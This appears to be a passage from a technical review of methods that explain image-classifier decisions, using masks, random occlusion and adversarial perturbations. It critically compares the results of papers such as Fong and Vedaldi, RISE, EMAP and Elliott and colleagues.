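The search controls how much of each pixel is deleted but not what replaces it. A pixel that already matches its replacement cannot change.

In what Fong and Vedaldi call the deletion game, the search minimises

λ Σ (1 − m(u)) + f_c(x + δ),

where f_c is the score of class c. This finds a small region whose removal greatly lowers the score. The preservation game instead looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high. The two can give quite different masks. If a photograph contains two dogs and either would be enough for the answer "dog", the deletion mask has to cover both, while the preservation mask needs only one.

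Neither game limits the lp norm of δ or requires a new label. The sum in the deletion game measures how much of the image the mask deletes, regardless of how much the pixels change. A deleted region can therefore look completely different from the original, which would be a drawback in a hidden attack but not in an explanation.

Even so, the search can exploit the same weaknesses as an adversarial attack. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask had swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting a pole, as intended. To discourage such patterns, Fong and Vedaldi use a coarse 28 × 28 mask and enlarge it smoothly, penalise differences between neighbouring mask values, and shift the image slightly at random so that the mask can't depend on exact pixel positions.

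Fong and Vedaldi call the classifier a black box in their paper's title, but they find the mask by gradient descent. Without gradients, measuring the slope for each of the 784 mask values would take 1,568 queries per step, or about 470,000 for the 300 steps they used. Checking whether deleting a finished mask's region lowers the score takes only one query. When they blurred a truck's back bumper, which another method had highlighted, the score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

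Kang, Jung and Lee (2019), in *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models*, reverse the deletion game by looking for regions that raise a class's score when blurred. In one image, blurring a moustache raised the score for "abaya", a garment worn by women. At first, repeated runs on the same image gave different masks. Kang and colleagues suspected that softmax was the cause, because a class's probability can rise either when its own raw score rises or when the others fall. They added a penalty that discourages one of these two changes, and the masks in their examples became consistent.

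### Averaging over random masks

RISE needs neither gradients nor an adversarial perturbation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random parts of the image and record the score of the class they want to explain. If M is a random mask and f is the score, the importance of pixel u is

S(u) = the average of f(x · M) over masks that keep u.

They estimate this from N masks by multiplying each mask by its score, adding up the results, and dividing by N times the average mask value. Pixels that tend to be visible when the score is high get high values.

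For example, suppose the score is 0.9 when regions A and B are both visible, 0.8 with only A, 0.2 with only B and 0.1 with neither. If each region is visible half the time, A's importance is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and B's is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. A region with no effect on the score would get 0.5, the average over all masks. Only differences between regions matter, so B is just slightly important, at 0.05 above that average compared with 0.35 for A, even though its value is not far below A's.

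To make each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues draw a small random grid, enlarge it smoothly and shift it by a random distance. They don't hide each pixel independently because the resulting speckle could itself have adversarial effects, and there would be far too many possible masks to sample well. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the formula is only approximate, because enlarging the grids produces partly hidden pixels.

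RISE can explain any class, including a wrong one. When a ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, the map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. RISE isn't designed to find the smallest change or to change the label. An adversarial perturbation would remove the cow prediction with a small change, which might involve pixels anywhere in the image.

An average over random masks can miss regions that matter only in combination. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, search for such combinations directly. Their method, TRACE, keeps exactly k regions of the image and replaces the rest with a baseline. To choose them, it draws a batch of random selections, queries the classifier with each, and makes regions that appear often in the best selections more likely to be drawn again.

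Gu and colleagues divided images into 64 regions in their ImageNet tests, which gives about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight regions. TRACE tests only a small sample of these selections, and its basic version needs one query for each new one. Gu and colleagues say that it returns the best mask it has tested, not a certified optimum. Like the preservation game, TRACE searches for evidence that is enough to support an answer and does not limit the size of the pixel changes.

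### Learning to produce minimal perturbations

All the methods so far start from scratch for each image. *EMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a network that produces a small adversarial perturbation for any input in one step. It is meant for any classifier, including those without useful gradients, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

Training has two stages. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues first collect the black box's answers to a set of inputs and train a surrogate network s to reproduce them. They then freeze s and train a second network, the generator g, which takes an input x and returns a perturbation g(x). With two classes, the generator minimises the sum over the training inputs of

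−log s_other(x + g(x)) + λ‖g(x)‖₂,

where s_other is the surrogate's probability for the class that the black box did not choose. The first term rewards a change of label, and the second keeps the perturbation small. (The paper's formula includes this log term for only one of the two classes, but its description of training on flipped labels implies both.)

The surrogate supplies the gradients for training g. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues first tried using the surrogate's gradient as the explanation, but the results changed when they retrained the network. Adding a generator made the results more stable. The perturbations from two runs on handwritten digits had an average cosine similarity of 0.95.

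The main comparison is with LIME, a popular method that explains one prediction at a time. LIME samples points around an input, obtains the black box's predictions for them and fits a linear model, giving nearby points more weight. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. They point towards the predicted class, while EMAP's perturbation points away from it, so Chapman-Rounds and colleagues reversed the perturbations before comparing the two methods.

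On "half moons", a standard dataset with two input features and two curved classes, the explanations for 2,000 points had an average cosine similarity of 0.936, which corresponds to an angle of about 21 degrees. Leaving out the smallest 10% of the perturbations, which belonged to points near the decision boundary, raised the similarity to 0.964.

This agreement is unsurprising, because the smallest l2 perturbation for a linear classifier is exactly parallel to the weights. Both methods should therefore find the same direction wherever the black box is nearly linear. The agreement is also weak evidence about images, which have thousands of dimensions rather than two.

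The methods agreed less on a dataset designed to be difficult, with an average similarity of 0.688. The dataset had a straight boundary between two classes and an extra cluster of one class on the wrong side, mixed with points of the other class. LIME's explanations for points in the cluster followed the overall trend and did not show that the cluster was unusual. EMAP's directions were partly wrong, but the perturbations were so small that Chapman-Rounds and colleagues had to enlarge them to make them visible. They suggest treating a very small perturbation as a warning that the classifier may be unsure.

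EMAP also produced perturbations for a random forest that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s. These perturbations removed part of the left-hand strokes of the 8s or partly filled the gaps in the 3s. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues displayed the pixels that changed by more than 0.2, a simple version of the thresholding procedure. The surrogate matched the forest's predictions on 98.3% of test images, and the generator had a success rate of 97.5%, apparently measured on the surrogate. The forest also misclassified the two perturbed digits shown in the paper.

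According to the paper's abstract, EMAP is an order of magnitude faster than methods such as LIME, but according to its list of contributions, the difference is five orders of magnitude "once constant overheads are taken into account". In the half-moons test, LIME took 214 seconds to explain 2,000 points, while EMAP took 53.5 seconds to train and 0.0132 seconds to produce the explanations. EMAP was therefore 4 times as fast with training included and about 16,000 times as fast without it.

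Neither number matches a claim in the paper. EMAP's advantage depends on how many explanations the user needs. At these speeds, it saves time only after about 500 explanations and is ten times as fast after about 5,000. It would not be 100,000 times as fast for any number of explanations.

EMAP only approximates the minimal perturbation, for two reasons. The surrogate's boundary may differ from the black box's, and a single generator must handle every input, so its perturbation for a particular input may be larger than necessary or fail. The user can check for failure by querying the black box once with x + g(x), and can then use patch restoration to remove unnecessary changes.

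### Adding up the steps of an attack

Attribution methods divide a change in a classifier's output among the pixels. Integrated gradients, a standard method, moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to x. At each step it multiplies every pixel's small change by that pixel's gradient, and then it adds up the results for each pixel. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in x never changes, so it gets no credit even if its darkness matters.

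An adversarial attack offers a different path, from x to an image with a different label. If Δx_i is the change to coordinate i in one step and g_i is the gradient of the loss at that step, the attribution is

A_i = the sum of Δx_i · g_i over all steps.

This solves the problem of the flat map. In the four-pixel example, the l∞ attack darkens every pixel by 0.1, but the weights are 4, 2, 2 and 1, so the pixels lower the margin by 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The first pixel has the largest effect, and the four contributions add up to the original margin of 0.9.

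AGI builds on this idea by adding up gradients along the path of an attack. AttEXplore also varies the image's frequencies to find perturbations that cross the decision boundaries of other models. Zhu and colleagues extended AttEXplore with ten attacks, most of them designed to transfer well, and called the best version AttEXplore++. They argue that perturbations that transfer better give better explanations.

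They tested this with an insertion score, which measures how quickly the class score recovers as pixels are restored in order of importance, and a deletion score, which measures how slowly it falls as they are removed. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. On all five networks tested, AttEXplore++ had better insertion scores than AttEXplore but worse deletion scores. On ResNet-50, the insertion score rose from 0.412 to 0.438 and the deletion score from 0.031 to 0.035. Zhu and colleagues give more weight to insertion because deleting pixels can itself have adversarial effects.

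The evidence that transfer itself causes the improvement is mixed. Momentum usually helps perturbations transfer, but on both transformers it lowered the insertion score compared with the basic iterative attack, from 0.457 to 0.407 on MaxViT-T and from 0.356 to 0.326 on ViT-B/16.

These methods need gradients, so a black-box user would have to compute them on a surrogate, and the result would partly explain the surrogate instead of the target model. With scores alone, the user can get a coarser attribution by adding δ to the image patch by patch and recording how much the margin falls after each addition. With 196 patches, this takes 196 queries once the original margin is known. The contributions add up exactly to the total fall, but each patch's share can depend on which patches were added before it, so a different order may give a different map.

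## Whether the masks show what the classifier relies on

A mask might be meant to cover the object in the photograph, to mark a region where a change is enough to alter the label, or to contain all the evidence that the classifier used. These regions can differ. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "sailing boat" as long as the hull is intact and so is the sail, the water, or both. The cabin doesn't affect the label.

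| Mask | Covers the boat | Changing it alters the label | Keeps the label by itself | Contains all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sail and water | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hull and sail | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hull, sail and cabin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hull, sail and water | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A mask that covers only the hull is correct, because changing the hull is enough to change the classifier's decision. But it is incomplete, because it leaves out the sail and the water, which also matter. A perfect outline of the boat is also incomplete, because it leaves out the water, and it includes a cabin that plays no part in the decision.

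### Flipping sets and sufficient sets

A flipping set is a set of regions that an attacker can change to alter the label. A sufficient set is a set of regions that, if left unchanged, preserves the label whatever happens to the other regions. A set of either kind is minimal if removing any region from it means it no longer meets its definition. In the example, the minimal flipping sets are {hull} and {sail, water}, and the minimal sufficient sets are {hull, sail} and {hull, water}.

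The list of sufficient sets and the list of flipping sets determine each other. A set of regions is a flipping set exactly when it shares a region with every sufficient set. If a set misses one of the sufficient sets, that sufficient set stays intact and preserves the label. If it overlaps all of them, the regions left intact are not sufficient, so some change to the other regions alters the label. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva connected explanations and adversarial examples through a duality of this kind in 2019.

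The same regions therefore appear in both lists, here the hull, the sail and the water, so finding every minimal flipping set would reveal all the regions that matter. But the list of these sets can be very long. If a label holds as long as any seven of twelve regions are intact, there are 924 minimal flipping sets, and a successful attack finds at most one.

An lp budget changes the condition from "whatever happens to the other regions" to "whatever happens to them within the budget", so the answer depends on ε. The four-pixel classifier from earlier has weights of 4, 2, 2 and 1 and a margin of 0.9. Under an l∞ budget of ε, changing these pixels can lower the margin by up to 4ε, 2ε, 2ε and ε respectively.

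| Budget ε | Minimal flipping sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| 0.2 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3, 4} | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3, 4} |
| 0.25 | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |

When the size of the change is 0.25, the sets have the same structure as in the boat example, with the fourth pixel corresponding to the cabin. The fourth pixel matters at 0.2 but not at 0.12, even though its weight is 1 throughout. The meaning of "the pixels that the classifier relies on" therefore depends on the size of the change.

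Flipping sets are also much easier to establish than sufficient sets, because one successful query proves that a set is a flipping set. Proving that a set is sufficient requires ruling out every allowed change to the other pixels, which takes the kind of certification used for lower bounds. *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) uses a weaker definition that a user can check with queries. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when one fixed masking value, such as black, replaces all the other pixels.

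### How well a perturbation locates the object

Elliott and colleagues provide the most detailed test of masks made from adversarial perturbations. They minimise

(m(x + δ) − T)² + λ′ Σ ‖C_l(x + δ) − C_l(x)‖₂² + λ‖δ‖₂²,

where C_l is the output of layer l and the sum runs over a chosen set of layers. In the ImageNet tests, T was −2, λ′ was 10,000 and λ was 1. The middle term is their perceptual penalty on changes to the intermediate layers, which a black-box user could compute only on a surrogate.

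The localisation test used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a VGG network. The researchers made a mask from each map as described in the previous section, drew a box around the mask and compared this box with a hand-drawn box around the object. A map counted as correct if the two boxes' overlap was at least half of the area they covered together. The table gives error rates for the three kinds of threshold. The "guided" version multiplies δ by the gradient. Grad-CAM, excitation backpropagation and integrated gradients are explanation methods that also use the network's internals.

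| Map | Fixed value | Share of pixels | Multiple of mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain l2 perturbation | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| With perceptual penalty | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| With penalty, guided | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

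The plain perturbation did slightly better than Grad-CAM and RISE at its best threshold. Adding the penalty improved the result by another 3 percentage points, or about 60 photographs. Every method failed on at least 40% of the photographs.

The threshold search was thorough, covering 20 fixed values, 20 shares of the pixels and 210 multiples of the mean. A poor choice of threshold changes the ranking. For example, the plain perturbation falls behind Grad-CAM if both use a fixed value. The choice of layers matters even more. On the first 1,000 photographs, Elliott and colleagues found that the unguided version's error ranged from 0.425 to 0.574 depending on which layers they penalised, although most choices gave between 0.44 and 0.48. They then used the best layers on all 2,000 photographs, including the 1,000 they had used to select them, while the competing methods ran with their supplied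 settings. A lead of 0.01 over excitation backpropagation and integrated gradients is only 20 photographs, so it could easily come from this selection.

A low localisation error shows that the mask covers the object, but not that the classifier used the object. In some of the failures that Elliott and colleagues display, the maps highlighted a person's legs behind a lawnmower, children near a tricycle and people in front of a mountain. They suggest that these things support the class. If so, the test counted correct explanations of the classifier as errors.

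The penalty makes a mask neater but might also make it less faithful. Elliott and colleagues designed it to exclude perturbations that exploit the network's fragility, but that fragility is a real property of the classifier, and an attacker without the penalty would exploit it. The penalised map shows only which changes alter the label when the intermediate layers are allowed to change a little, not everything the label depends on.

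### Deleting, inserting and pointing

The deletion and insertion scores come closer to testing reliance. Deletion turns pixels grey here, and a map scores well if the pixels it ranks first are a set whose removal changes the label. Insertion restores pixels to a blurred image, so a map scores well if the pixels it ranks first are enough to recover the label. For the sailing boat, a map that ranks the hull first and the cabin second would score perfectly on deletion, since greying the hull changes the label. It would score badly on insertion, because restoring the hull and the cabin is not enough to recover the label.

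Elliott and colleagues ran both tests on 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain l2 perturbation, no blur | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Plain l2 perturbation, blurred | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| With penalty, no blur | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| With penalty, most blur | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Difference between the photograph and a blurred copy | 0.14 | 0.59 |

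The penalised perturbation had the best deletion score of any method, but only without blur, and its best insertion score came with the most blur. The map in the last row doesn't involve the classifier and only marks where the photograph has fine detail, yet its insertion score was higher than that of the plain perturbation. A fairly good insertion score is therefore weak evidence that a map describes a particular classifier, since restoring sharp detail to a blurred picture raises the score regardless of what the classifier relies on.

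In the pointing game, each method picks the most important point for a class in a photograph, and the answer is correct if the point falls on an object of that class. Elliott and colleagues used PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs. The penalised perturbation was correct 85.1% of the time and the plain one 81.2%, compared with 86.6% for Grad-CAM and 86.7% for RISE. Always choosing the centre was correct 69.6% of the time. On the difficult photographs, which have small objects and a distracting class, the penalised perturbation scored 69.0% and RISE 75.4%.

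Centring also helped the perturbation maps. The maps needed heavy blurring, which Elliott and colleagues note shifts a map's peak towards the middle of the image. When they limited the blur, the score fell to 78.8% for the plain perturbation but only to 84.8% for the penalised one.

Elliott and colleagues also checked whether the map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer and working backwards. On three photographs, the map first spread from the object to other objects and textured areas, and then mostly disappeared. A map that merely traced edges would have stayed the same, so the check rules out this failure, but a map can pass it and still leave out most of the evidence.

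### Allowing changes only in chosen regions

A more direct test is to confine δ to the masked region and compare the attack with the same attack in a random region of equal area. If the masked region matters more than others, the attack inside it should need a smaller perturbation or fewer queries. Success inside the mask shows very little without this comparison, because a large budget can make every region look important. For a linear classifier with evenly spread weights, an attack confined to any region with 17% of the pixels succeeds once the l∞ budget is about six times the whole-image minimum.

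Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) made such a comparison in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*. They used a gradient attack to compute perturbations on one of three ImageNet networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and tested whether the perturbations transferred to another. They confined δ to a central square, a frame around the edge, or randomly scattered pixels, with almost equal numbers of pixels in each case. For each pair of networks, they started with 2,000 images on which the unconfined attack had transferred.

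Averaged over the six pairs of different networks, 61% of the images still transferred with 17% of the pixels, 68% with 28% and 78% with 45%. The paper's abstract gives an overall average of 76%, but these figures average 69%. The percentages combine all three kinds of region, so they don't show which kind succeeded most often. The l2 norms are reported separately for each kind, and the next table averages their means over the same six pairs.

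| Share of pixels | Centre | Random pixels | Outer frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 4.27 | 5.59 | 6.63 |
| 28% | 4.94 | 5.74 | 6.55 |
| 45% | 5.86 | 6.41 | 6.95 |

When attacks were limited to 17% of the pixels, those on the centre needed the smallest perturbation and those on the frame the largest for all six pairs. The object is usually in the centre, so this is reasonable evidence that networks are more sensitive there. It is not evidence about masks, because Ozbulak and colleagues used the same square for every photograph.

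The title's claim that confinement reduces norms needs careful interpretation. The average norm without confinement was 5.80, higher than for the smaller centre squares, but restricting which pixels can change cannot lower the true minimum norm. The attack changes every allowed pixel by the same amount at each step, so allowing more pixels to change can increase the l2 norm without helping the attack. The averages also leave out images that stopped transferring, which were probably the harder ones.

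Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested a separate mask for each image. To make each mask, they ran Grad-CAM on a surrogate, VGG-16, and kept the pixels at or above the map's average. They then attacked Inception-v3 with a score-based random search that turned selected pixels white. They ran separate searches inside the mask, outside it, and in random areas covering 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the image. The table shows success rates on 410 photographs from the web.

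| Photographs | Inside the mask | Outside the mask | Random areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 85.7% | 61.3% | 80.4% to 82.2% |
| Transport | 92.2% | 69.6% | 87.2% to 90.2% |
| Traffic signs | 83.3% | 55.1% | 75.6% to 82.1% |

The mask was the best place to attack, but its lead over the best random area was only 1 to 4 percentage points. The difference in queries was clearer. On animal images where both searches fooled the classifier, the search inside the mask took an average of 412 queries, and the one outside took 783. When the mask was compared with random areas covering 20% of the image, the averages were 552 queries for the mask and 827 for the random areas.

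The random areas did not match each mask's size. This probably matters little for the animals, where the success rate hardly changed as the random area grew from 20% to 80% of the image. The results from outside the mask are more informative. Except on images the classifier had already got wrong, every success there shows that the mask was not a sufficient set, because the label changed while the mask stayed intact. For most of these photographs, the mask left out pixels that could change the label, at least when the attacker may turn them white.

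One of Xiang and colleagues' examples is weaker evidence than it seems that the masks show what the classifier relies on. A ResNet-50 recognised a Siberian husky with 51.8% confidence, and with 66.0% after they removed the background. With only the background, the confidence was 0.26%. The dog was therefore enough to preserve the label. But removing the background raised the confidence by 14 percentage points, so either the background or the blank area that replaced it affected the result.

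Xiang and colleagues also report that confining a gradient-estimation attack to the mask cut its queries on ResNet-50 from 35,770 to 19,124. That attack queries small groups of pixels in turn, so a random region of the same size should reduce the queries per step by about as much, but they did not run that control for this attack. In the random search on the same network, confinement reduced the average number of queries by only 10%, from 452 to 405. Starting from a surrogate's perturbation inside the mask reduced the average to 223.

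The most recent of these attacks is Ho, Nguyen and Le's *SPARC*, presented at ESANN 2026. It divides an image into superpixels (groups of similar neighbouring pixels), ranks them with a version of RISE that hides whole superpixels, and perturbs them in groups, most important first, until the label changes. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, it succeeded 99.6% of the time, with averages of 72 queries and an l2 norm of 2.62. Three earlier superpixel attacks succeeded on 67.4% to 87.5%.

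Ho and colleagues describe the attack as highly interpretable, but they don't report a run with the superpixels in random order. So the good results might come from the ranking, or from changing all the pixels in a superpixel together, which helps for the same reason as the squares in Square Attack. The 72 queries include those used to make the map, so the ranking must often be based on very few random masks.

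### Different masks for the same image

If an attack has several minima, repeated runs can return different masks. Brendel and colleagues, for example, ran the Boundary Attack ten times and got two different perturbations. Such differences do not show that the masks are arbitrary, because more than one mask can be correct. For the sailing boat, {hull} and {sail, water} are both correct answers, though neither is the whole explanation.

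An attacker can look for further flipping sets by forbidding changes to some of the regions in the sets already found. After finding {hull}, the attacker forbids changes to the hull and finds {sail, water}. Any other minimal flipping set must avoid the hull and at least one of the other two regions. The attacker therefore searches once with the hull and sail forbidden, and once with the hull and water forbidden. If both searches fail, the list is complete.

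Listing the sets of regions that flip the classification works only if the searches are reliable, because a black-box search can miss a set without any sign that the list is incomplete. Counting how often each region appears over many random runs is easier, but the counts depend partly on the attack. If a search finds the hull in nine runs out of ten and a pair of regions in the tenth, the hull will look nine times as important as the pair, even if the only reason is that a single region is easier to find.

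### What replaces the hidden pixels

Methods that hide regions have a different problem, because a photograph with a grey or black patch is unlike the images on which the classifier was trained. Chanchal and colleagues used several masking values to find minimal sets of pixels that kept the label "ibex" for a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat. None of the sets they show for ordinary masking values contained any part of the animal, so the replacement pixels must have contributed to the answer.

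Random noise is not a neutral fill either. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, gave 1,000 images of pure noise to several ImageNet networks. VGG-16 classified 98.9% of them as doormats, and DenseNet-121 classified 93.6% as prayer rugs. Filling a region with noise may therefore add evidence for "doormat" as well as remove evidence for the original class.

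Chanchal and colleagues avoid filling hidden pixels with masking values by switching off the parts of the network that respond to those pixels. This requires access to the network's internals, and their implementation works only for convolutional networks. They also placed the resulting sets of pixels on other photographs. Even with this method, sets chosen to retain at least 90% of the original confidence kept the label on only about 20% of those photographs, so a set that is sufficient against one replacement is evidently far from sufficient against all of them.

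A small adversarial perturbation has an advantage over hiding parts of the image because it leaves no blank patches. But it moves the image in a direction in which ordinary photographs hardly ever vary, so the classifier's response may again reflect how it handles unfamiliar inputs rather than how it classified the original.

One way to test whether masks show what a classifier relies on is to compare its responses to partly hidden images with its response to complete ones. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) takes two complete images that differ in one factor, such as the background, gradually reveals both, and records the difference between their scores at each stage. If the complete images have clearly different scores, earlier differences count as evidence when they have the same sign as the final difference and as contradiction when they have the opposite sign. If the complete images have almost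 equal scores, all the earlier differences count as fragility.

Suppose the differences over four stages are 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for one pair, and 0.3, −0.1, 0.6 and 0 for another. The average absolute difference is 0.25 for both. Nine tenths of that is evidence for the first pair, but all of it is fragility for the second, because the factor makes no difference once the images are complete. A method that averages over partly hidden images, as RISE does, could give both factors the same importance.

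In tests on 72 ImageNet-9 models, the largest of the three components matched the model's separately measured behaviour in 96.4% of cases, while the size of the response alone matched it in 35.0%. The second figure is low by design, because the test compared cases of nearly equal size and guessing among three answers would succeed about a third of the time. A result more relevant to masks is that changing only the way the images were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80% and more than quadrupled fragility, while evidence barely changed. Much of what a hiding method measures can therefore depend on how it hides things. DECAF needs only scores, so a black-box user can run it, but it doesn't identify the cause of a fragile response.

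### Patterns that people do not recognise

Even a perfectly faithful mask might make no sense to a person. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and others, 2019) argues that perturbations exploit patterns that really predict the class but that people can't perceive. In the main experiment, as Menn and colleagues describe it, a network learned from images with targeted perturbations, each labeled with its target class, so a perturbed dog might be labeled "cat". The network still classified up to 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Since the visible objects did not match the training labels, it must have learned something useful from the perturbations.

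If this is right, a mask scattered regardless of where the object is may accurately show what the classifier relies on, and choosing the mask that looks most sensible would then reject the accurate one. It would also undermine localisation tests, which depend on the evidence being where a person would look for it.

Menn and colleagues reply that the patterns are recognisable but hidden by noise. They computed non-targeted perturbations on 270 networks, using ten noisy copies of each image, and averaged the 2,700 results for each image. They then reversed the sign, because a perturbation that weakens the evidence for a class tends to look like a negative of it. Twelve people sorted 200 of these averaged perturbations into 20 classes with an average accuracy of 80.7%, after the researchers had dropped the highest and lowest scores in each group. VGG-16, which was not among the 270 networks,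 classified 56% of the averaged perturbations correctly, compared with 5.5% of perturbations from a single ResNet-50. Guessing would give 5%.

When they changed every pixel by 0.02, the averaged perturbations also reduced the average accuracy of four other networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. The single-network perturbations reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 that produced them to zero, but left three other networks at 63.3%.

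The averaged perturbations are good evidence that networks share sensitivities to recognisable features. They are much weaker evidence about a mask for one classifier, because averaging removes whatever is peculiar to each network, and the ResNet-50 result suggests that the peculiar part matters a great deal to that network's output. Menn and colleagues attribute the 63.3% result to recognisable features in the perturbations, while Ilyas and others attribute it to unrecognisable ones. Averaging doesn't rule out the second explanation, since both kinds of feature could be present. A black-box user also can't average over 270 copies of the classifier, and averaging over surrogates would explain the surrogates rather than the classifier.

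Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, find it paradoxical that a network could perform visual tasks that are meaningful to people while using features that are not. They compute one perturbation that pushes many different images towards a chosen class, and recognisable shapes from that class appear in it. They argue that a perturbation for a single image is a poor guide to a classifier's general character because it contains information about only one input. But their method also strengthens the parts of the perturbation that strongly activate the network's deeper layers, so some of the shapes' clarity may come from that selection.

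### Clearer maps from robust networks

Adversarial training often makes perturbations easier to recognise. Akhtar and colleagues cite work by Tsipras and others that found visible features of the target class in perturbations against adversarially trained networks. They also cite a separate study that found the same after training with a gradient penalty. The ostrich maps by Awad and colleagues fit this pattern.

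Menn and colleagues offer an explanation based on the size of the gradient. Suppose two neighbouring pixels carry the same information, and the score has to rise by 2 when both brighten by 1. The network's gradient could be (2, 0), with an l2 norm of 2, or (1, 1), with an l2 norm of 1.41. They argue that adversarial training favours small gradients. If so, it favours (1, 1), which marks both pixels. Over a whole object, the same preference would fill in the gaps and produce a more complete shape.

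Such training might make the map for the sailing boat show both the sail and the water, where it had shown only one, but it would do so by changing the classifier. A clear map of an adversarially trained network is evidence about that network, and the ordinary network with the scattered map may really rely on scattered patterns. Someone who needs understandable explanations could deploy the robust network and accept some loss of accuracy on ordinary images, but can't use its map to explain an ordinary classifier already in use.
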